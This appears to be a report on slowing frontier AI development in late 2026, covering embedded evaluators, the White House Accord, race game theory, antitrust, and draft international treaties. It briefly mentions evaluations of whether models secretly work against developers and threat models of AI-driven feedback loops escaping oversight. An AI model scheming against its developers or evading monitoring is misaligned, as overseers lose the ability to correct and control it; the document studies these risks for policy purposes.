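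### Outsiders with a company badge

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's people, systems and records. In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic promised to bring them in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12.

Anthropic has so far gone further. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

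Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has set up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish.

The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company. Its AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. An evaluator that could lose a valuable partner has a reason to be lenient, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

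OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. The table draws on the terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; staff contacts need approval |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of monitoring isn't yet settled |
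| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and unreleased models, which is much more than outside testers normally see. Critics say this access still falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more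 people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee who wanted to report a breach of a cap would therefore have little reason to approach Apollo. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, which thezvi says was ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may discourage others.

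Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine, and it might need to use that right. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, accused Meinke of misrepresenting the initial access and said Apollo could ask for more. Neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

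None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. This is the most important gap for verifying a cap, because an evaluator may learn a great deal about a model's behavior without finding out whether the company kept a waiting period or a limit on its agents' compute.

Time is another constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers from METR and Redwood Research who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Evaluators checking how far AI has taken over a company's research may have to rely on AI in the same way.

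### The auditors of the White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised outside audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports. The agreement is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

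It originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the administration agreed to some on December 3. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its controls by December 31. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

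Each company chooses its own auditor and negotiates the scope. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a common testing method, and that the signatories will meet regularly to set the standards themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. If so, a company might meet its commitment with a short study of one training run.

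AI auditors have no equivalent of the accounting rules that determine what a financial auditor must examine and prevent a client from excluding half its bank accounts. METR has proposed some rules for embedded evaluators, including interviewing staff privately, publishing findings quickly, and disclosing redactions and limits on access. To verify a cap, auditors would also need the right to choose which computing jobs and code changes to inspect, without warning the company.

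The accord contains no cap for auditors to verify. The dangers it names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls against all of these work as intended without asking how much of the work of building the next model AI had done.

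## Why is restraint by one developer or one country not enough?

The companies that signed the White House Accord accepted auditors but no cap. Any of them could adopt a cap alone, but it would bear all the losses from slowing down while its rivals carried on. Alder and Birch, the two imagined developers from before, can each either hold, which means keeping a limit, or race. The first number in each cell is Alder's payoff and the second is Birch's.

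| | Birch holds | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alder races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch holds, Alder gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding. If Birch races, Alder gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding. Alder gets one point more by racing whatever Birch does, and Birch is in the same position. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each company gains by breaking its promise even if the other keeps its own.

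Now lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.

| | Birch holds | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Alder races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alder now does better to hold if Birch holds, but it still does better to race if Birch races, so its choice depends on what it expects Birch to do. If Alder thinks Birch will hold with probability *q*, its average payoff is 3*q* from holding and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1, from racing. Holding is better when *q* is above one half. The same two companies will both hold if they trust each other and both race if they don't.

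### What could change the payoffs

Believing that racing is dangerous lowers the payoff a developer or country expects from racing alone. Suppose winning is worth 4 if the winner keeps control of its AI and nothing if it doesn't. With a 50% chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 2 on average, which is its payoff in the second game. Any chance above 25% makes racing alone worth less than the 3 that each side gets when both hold.

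Both companies have to believe this. If only Alder does, Birch still has the payoffs of the first game and races. Alder expects that, so it races too, even though it thinks racing is dangerous.

The belief that AI progress could escape human control is now common within the leading US companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI progress will accelerate beyond human understanding or control. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. There is less sign of this belief in China. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that an engineer who worked on DeepSeek's latest models rejected the idea of pacing because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI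 to keep advanced AI open and affordable. His view may not be typical in China, but he objects to the US companies' motives, so more evidence of danger wouldn't necessarily change his mind.

Verification can change the payoffs even if nobody fears a loss of control. Suppose inspectors catch a lone racer with probability *d*, early enough for the other company to start racing as well. The racer then gets 1 instead of 4, so the average payoff from racing alone is 4 − 3*d*. This falls below 3 once *d* is above one third, and reaches 2 when *d* is two thirds. Three independent methods that each catch half of all violations would lower the average to about 1.4. Verification also raises *q*, because a company has more reason to expect its rival to hold if it knows the rival is under inspection. If the inspectors find the violation only after the racer has an unbeatable lead, the payoff stays at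 4.

### A race with several teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s*, the winning team's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

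A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when enmity is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it expects to gain ε·s·e/µ. The extra risk of disaster matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

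s = µ/(e·n)

If this is above 1, every team takes full precautions. The table gives the probability of disaster for µ = 1, using the paper's formulas for this case and for two others in which teams know more.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
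| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause the disaster, and it has less reason to be careful. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

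In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the danger also grows when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. This is a problem for early-warning indicators, since every company can use published capability scores to see how close the race is. But the teams in the model learn only about capability. They can't check how careful their rivals are being or make an agreement that depends on it. An evaluator could confirm that a company is keeping to a limit without publishing how far ahead the company is. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

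The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has a single winner and a single round, and the values of µ and *e* are arbitrary. Its most useful result may be that teams cut safety if they dislike losing enough, even though every team knows exactly how dangerous that is. So a shared belief in the danger doesn't guarantee restraint among companies or countries that see a rival's victory as a catastrophe in itself.

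Full compliance with an agreement also becomes less likely as more parties join. If five parties sign and each complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all five comply is 0.95^5, or 0.77. With ten parties it is 0.60. Ten is a realistic number, since it would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Xiaomi in China. For a 90% chance that all ten comply, each would have to be about 99% reliable.

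In practice, the developers' probabilities of complying aren't independent. One company's breach gives the others a reason to race, while a good inspection system makes all of them more likely to comply. A breach by a developer close to the frontier could end the agreement, while one by a developer two years behind may do little harm.

### What happened when Anthropic slowed down

Anthropic tested unilateral restraint on a small scale in late 2026, when it moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. The company will extend it if progress on safety by January is unsatisfactory, according to the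 article. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called six weeks substantial in an industry where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run probably had a tiny effect on AI progress. According to Lifland, the median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model is that it delayed dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic didn't stop its research, so its staff and AI agents could keep looking for better methods to use in January.

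There is no sign that Amodei's call for a slowdown in September delayed any developer's launches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month that autumn, after Amodei's call, and Anthropic itself released two on November 9. None of these releases was a response to the training delay, which Amodei announced on November 30. Release dates are also a poor measure of how fast research is moving.

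A rival would also have had trouble confirming that Anthropic was holding. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The best outside evidence is the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed on October 26, which already mentioned a delay of more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real. But in the second game Alder holds only if it expects Birch to hold, and a line in a prospectus's risk factors is a weak basis for that expectation.

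Amodei responds that one company can change what the others do. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practices. The promise to embed evaluators spread this way from Anthropic to OpenAI, although OpenAI's evaluators got less access. This "race to the top" probably works best for practices that demand little of a company. Hosting evaluators requires desks and passwords, but a long delay could make a company fall behind the frontier.

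### Can a leader spend its lead?

A company with a lead can slow down for a while and still be ahead. The games are too pessimistic about this case, because in them a company that holds back alone gets nothing.

A leader that slows down alone can delay its progress only by the length of its lead before a follower catches up. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and the follower keeps its usual pace. The leader could stop for seven months or work at half speed for 14 months, and in either case the follower would draw level at the end of that period.

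A single US company can hold back for only a few months before it loses its lead. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

The United States as a whole has a longer lead over China than any one US developer has over its rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Epoch AI finding that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average, and adds two months because US companies tend to keep their best models internal for longer. Amodei says the gap is rarely more than six to twelve months. A US law that slowed every American developer equally could use this longer lead without changing which of them is ahead.

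ChinaTalk argues that the leader could also delay for longer, because Chinese developers depend on US progress. They train on the outputs of US models, copy methods that US companies have already proved, and buy datasets more cheaply a few months later. If the leader slows down, they have less to copy. In the example above, if the follower drops to three quarters of its usual pace when the leader drops to half, it needs 28 months to catch up instead of 14, and the leader can delay its work by 14 months in total. On this view, the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement with China. thezvi also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

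No one has measured how much the follower would slow down. The lead may also be too short. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than the lead he describes. Lifland wants many years and concludes that this probably requires an international agreement. He sees restraint by one country mainly as a way to reach that agreement. The pause he favors would show China that the United States is serious, and he would then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the lead. In the second game, the pause is an attempt to raise Birch's estimate of *q* above one half.

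A company also has to race to get a lead. Amodei concedes that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the whole field. A company that gets a lead is not obliged to use any of it for safety.

### Chip controls and copying

Export controls are meant to lengthen the American lead by keeping advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. In an interview in February 2025, Amodei proposed using them to hold a two-year lead and devoting part of that time to safeguards, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. He warned that if the two countries were level, neither would be able to slow down. Less than two years later, he put the lead at a year or less.

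ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the top US developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese developers, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese developers make up about half of that lead by training on the outputs of US models.

Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling of the ratio adds a little over three months of lead. If US developers gave up half their compute for safety, they would lose about three months. ChinaTalk therefore argues that a limit on compute would shorten the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Giving up three quarters would be riskier, because it would shorten the lead by six and a half months. That is all the lead that remains after copying, unless Chinese developers then had less to copy.

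By the same calculation, export controls that halved China's compute would add about three months to the lead. Ending the copying of models would add about six and a half months, the same as cutting China's compute to a quarter. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants stronger protection against both copying and theft of models, as well as controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

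It is hard to stop developers from copying a model by training on its outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defenses have cut the data that copiers harvest by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. The defenses mostly hide a model's reasoning. When a model writes software on a customer's computer, the customer can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a Chinese developer can train on that record. ChinaTalk judges that China has copied most in agentic coding and is closest to the United States there. The US lead may therefore be shortest in coding, the skill that matters most for building the next model.

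Export controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lower enmity always reduces the risk, and they suggest lowering enmity by building trust and sharing technology. Cutting off a rival's chips could easily increase it. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls, but China would then have to accept a limit that would help preserve its disadvantage.

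### Why US companies can't simply agree to slow down

If US developers want to use the national lead to slow down, they have to do it together, and an agreement to do so might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most cooperation between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat an agreement that only restricts output as illegal in itself, even if the companies meant well. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a pact to slow down AI development this way. Joint safety research would be much easier to defend in court, as long as each company still set its own timetable.

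Amodei foresaw the problem in his September 12 essay, writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies had agreed to a slowdown that would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence, they cite the public replies in which Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay the day it appeared.

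The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation, but they object to a joint decision to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their central claim, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Public praise for an essay seems weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to be wary of anything more explicit.

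AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep out new ones. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet any company with a specific concern.

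Many specialists prefer official guidance to an antitrust exemption. Companies have had little guidance since December 2024, when the government withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* noted in July 2026 that the government hadn't yet replaced them. In November, most of the antitrust experts on a panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan in advance. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

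Guidance would probably be enough to let AI companies share information about security flaws, dangerous incidents and ways to test models. The agencies issued a similar statement in 2014 on sharing technical information about cybersecurity threats. But companies that want to set a common pace would have to discuss capabilities, training plans and release dates, which are much closer to what they compete on. Guidance also describes only how the agencies intend to enforce the law. Courts may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs like the four subscribers could still sue.

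A law that sets the same limit for every developer avoids this problem, because the companies don't have to agree on anything. It also changes the first game more than inspections or a shared fear of disaster do. If every racer is sure to lose 2 points as a penalty, a lone racer gets 2 and two racers get −1 each. Holding is then the best choice whatever the other company does, so neither has to trust the other. But Alder and Birch are in different countries, and Alder's government can't fine Birch. Unless Birch's government imposes the same penalty, Birch still does better by racing, and Alder's government has to decide whether to keep punishing its own company for keeping up.

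## What would an international agreement contain, and how close are governments to one?

Birch would have no reason to race if its government imposed the same penalty as Alder's. The two governments would first have to agree on a limit, a way to check each other and a response to breaches. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft of such an agreement so far, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to stop everyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

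The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has that ability, so members would treat any unauthorized AI development beyond the draft's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

### Who would decide

Any country could join, but the agreement depends on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

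The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would track chips, review training runs and define forbidden research, and either country could veto its decisions.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would make it hard for Taiwan to sign an international AI agreement. It isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement that also includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

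### Limits on training

| Planned training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No restrictions |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times that much compute. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties have also set limits below existing levels. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

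People have downloaded too many copies of existing models for anyone to recall them, so the draft lets people keep running them. The lower cap on further training would prevent major upgrades to these models.

For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. It could use only methods on an approved list, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Inspectors from the United States and China could each stop a run by a company from the other country.

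Compute limits have to fall as algorithms improve. The head of the technical body could lower them immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore undo the change by withholding approval.

### Chips and research

Within 120 days, countries would have to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into sites that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely to run existing models, but would have to switch off any that inspectors couldn't monitor. Chip factories would have to let inspectors track their output or stop making AI chips.

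The deadline looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find but that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Under the timetable in their own appendix, countries register the smallest clusters only in the second year.

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming fast, low-precision arithmetic. That two-year delay offers much less protection if algorithms keep improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, then three years from now the same 16 chips could match today's two-year run in 27 days.

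The draft would therefore also ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

Inspectors would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They concede that a small group with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on a different approach to AI. Penalties might work better alongside job offers. In 1994, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists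 employed in peaceful research.

AI agents make this part of the draft look dated. Scher and colleagues judged at the time that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer simply by being run. Since then, Claude has come to write most of Anthropic's code, and METR has attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI. The draft would let such models keep running on monitored chips, where inspectors would struggle to tell AI research from customer service.

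According to the draft's commentary, once AI can do much of AI development, an agreement has to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which requires more invasive measures. The draft doesn't specify those measures, so in its present form it might cap the size of new models without stopping a software feedback loop.

### Breaches and withdrawal

A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days and then ask for a "challenge inspection" of a particular site. The suspected country would have to grant access within 24 hours. It would face at most 20 such inspections a year and could reject individual inspectors.

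The Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory, and probably also a formal finding that it had broken the rules. The two countries would depend heavily on their own intelligence services to check on each other, though the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both.

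If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a member with credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence could take "protective actions" against it, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centers. The attacker would have to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and could not annex territory. Other members would agree not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Both were attacks on a country without nuclear weapons.

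A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It would remain open to attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and nobody could easily force the United States or China to give up its chips before withdrawing.

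Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. The two countries could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or use chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licenses. Either would make withdrawal much less attractive, but each country would have to trust the other not to switch off its data centers during an unrelated dispute.

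### A joint laboratory or an agreement to meet

Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, only a joint research body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could exceed the compute cap. Scientists from all member countries would work there on controlling powerful AI, without having to race competitors. A companion draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, sets out the cap in treaty form.

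Regulators would also get a "kill switch", which is mostly a set of procedures for monitoring developers, raising an alarm if the risk became too high, and contacting companies or cloud providers to stop a training run or withdraw a model. They would practice every few months, for instance by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Such drills could be useful under almost any agreement, because they would show in advance how long a halt takes.

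The consortium would have an advantage over MIRI's ban if safety researchers need to study stronger models than the ban allows. But a runaway could start inside the consortium, and the United States would have to share its most advanced work with China. President Trump ruled that out in September 2026, saying of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Miotti and Wasil had hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of Britain's 2023 summit, but three years after the summit none has signed one.

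The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members to explore a much lighter design, an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". States could then agree on what counts as a warning without agreeing on how to respond. That would be much easier to sign because no government would have to accept a limit in advance.

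The drawback is that developers could carry on while governments talked. At their recent pace, Anthropic's models would gain about seven points on the company's capability index during three months of negotiations. States could set the threshold seven points lower to allow for this. They could also require the developer to freeze its research compute until the meeting ended, though this would shift the incentive to drag out the talks from the leading country to its rivals.

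Someone would also have to report that a model had crossed the threshold. Models would usually cross it inside a company, months before release, so even an agreement to meet would need outside evaluators with access to unreleased models.

### How to bring in holdouts

The least coercive approach is to reward countries for joining. Members of MIRI's agreement could buy AI chips and run existing models under supervision, and members of MAGIC would get technical help. This should appeal to countries with little AI industry, but it offers much less to China or the United States. A country might also join, build chip factories and then leave. MIRI's draft therefore allows most chip sales between members but requires the Executive Council's consent for sales of chipmaking equipment.

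Both proposals also include sanctions, which work best against countries that can't retaliate. In 2025, China responded to American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, and in September 2026 the two governments were still working on US concerns about supplies, according to CBS News. Sanctions over AI could easily provoke a similar response.

Denying chips to countries that refuse to join is more promising because so few companies make them. But Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, which is also building its own supply chain. By their figures, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about three hours. A ban on new chips would do little to stop a country with such a stockpile from breaking a cap that low, though it could keep the country from building much larger models.

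The harshest approach relies on threats and doesn't need a treaty. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centers. Each state would expect this and so hold back.

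For this to work, rivals have to notice the project in time, but a software feedback loop could run inside data centers that look ordinary. Destroying one of them might not achieve much if the developer had copies of its models elsewhere. States also haven't agreed on which projects would justify an attack, so one might attack a project that its owner considered routine.

The threat also has to be believable. Suppose that a successful attack on Birch would bring both countries back to holding, which Alder's government values at 3, and that it values a war at −20. If the alternative is a race worth 1, attacking makes sense only if the chance of war is below about 9%. If Alder's government instead expects the race to end in a disaster worth −10, attacking makes sense even if the chance of war is as high as about 57%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a problem with this kind of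 deterrence. The governments that take the danger of AI most seriously can make the most convincing threats, but they are also the most likely to start a war.

The protective actions MIRI proposes have some of the same problems. Agreed limits and inspections would at least clarify what could provoke an attack, and a suspected country would usually get a chance to explain itself first.

### The Call for Control

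Governments have not signed anything like either proposal. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control on September 21, 2026. By then, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission.

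Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch. Without the two leading AI powers, the signatories can't cap frontier development directly. They have some influence over chips because one of them, the Netherlands, is home to the chip-machine maker ASML.

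The Call isn't binding and doesn't name any thresholds. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Testing before deployment might miss models that a company uses only internally. Governments would share reports of serious incidents, which could help them notice warning signs sooner.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, and agreements with individual states give its inspectors access. The Call leaves all such powers to later negotiations. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked member states to explore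 the idea.

### Washington and Shenzhen

That same month, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. But Trump also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and CBS News quotes him as putting the American lead at a year or more. He had already dismissed international guardrails in a September post, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as quoted in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

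Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

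Xi's wording is broader than Bessent's and could in principle cover AI that builds its own successor, but neither account mentions limits on AI research. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Bessent said in the same interview that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

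### The Manchester Compact

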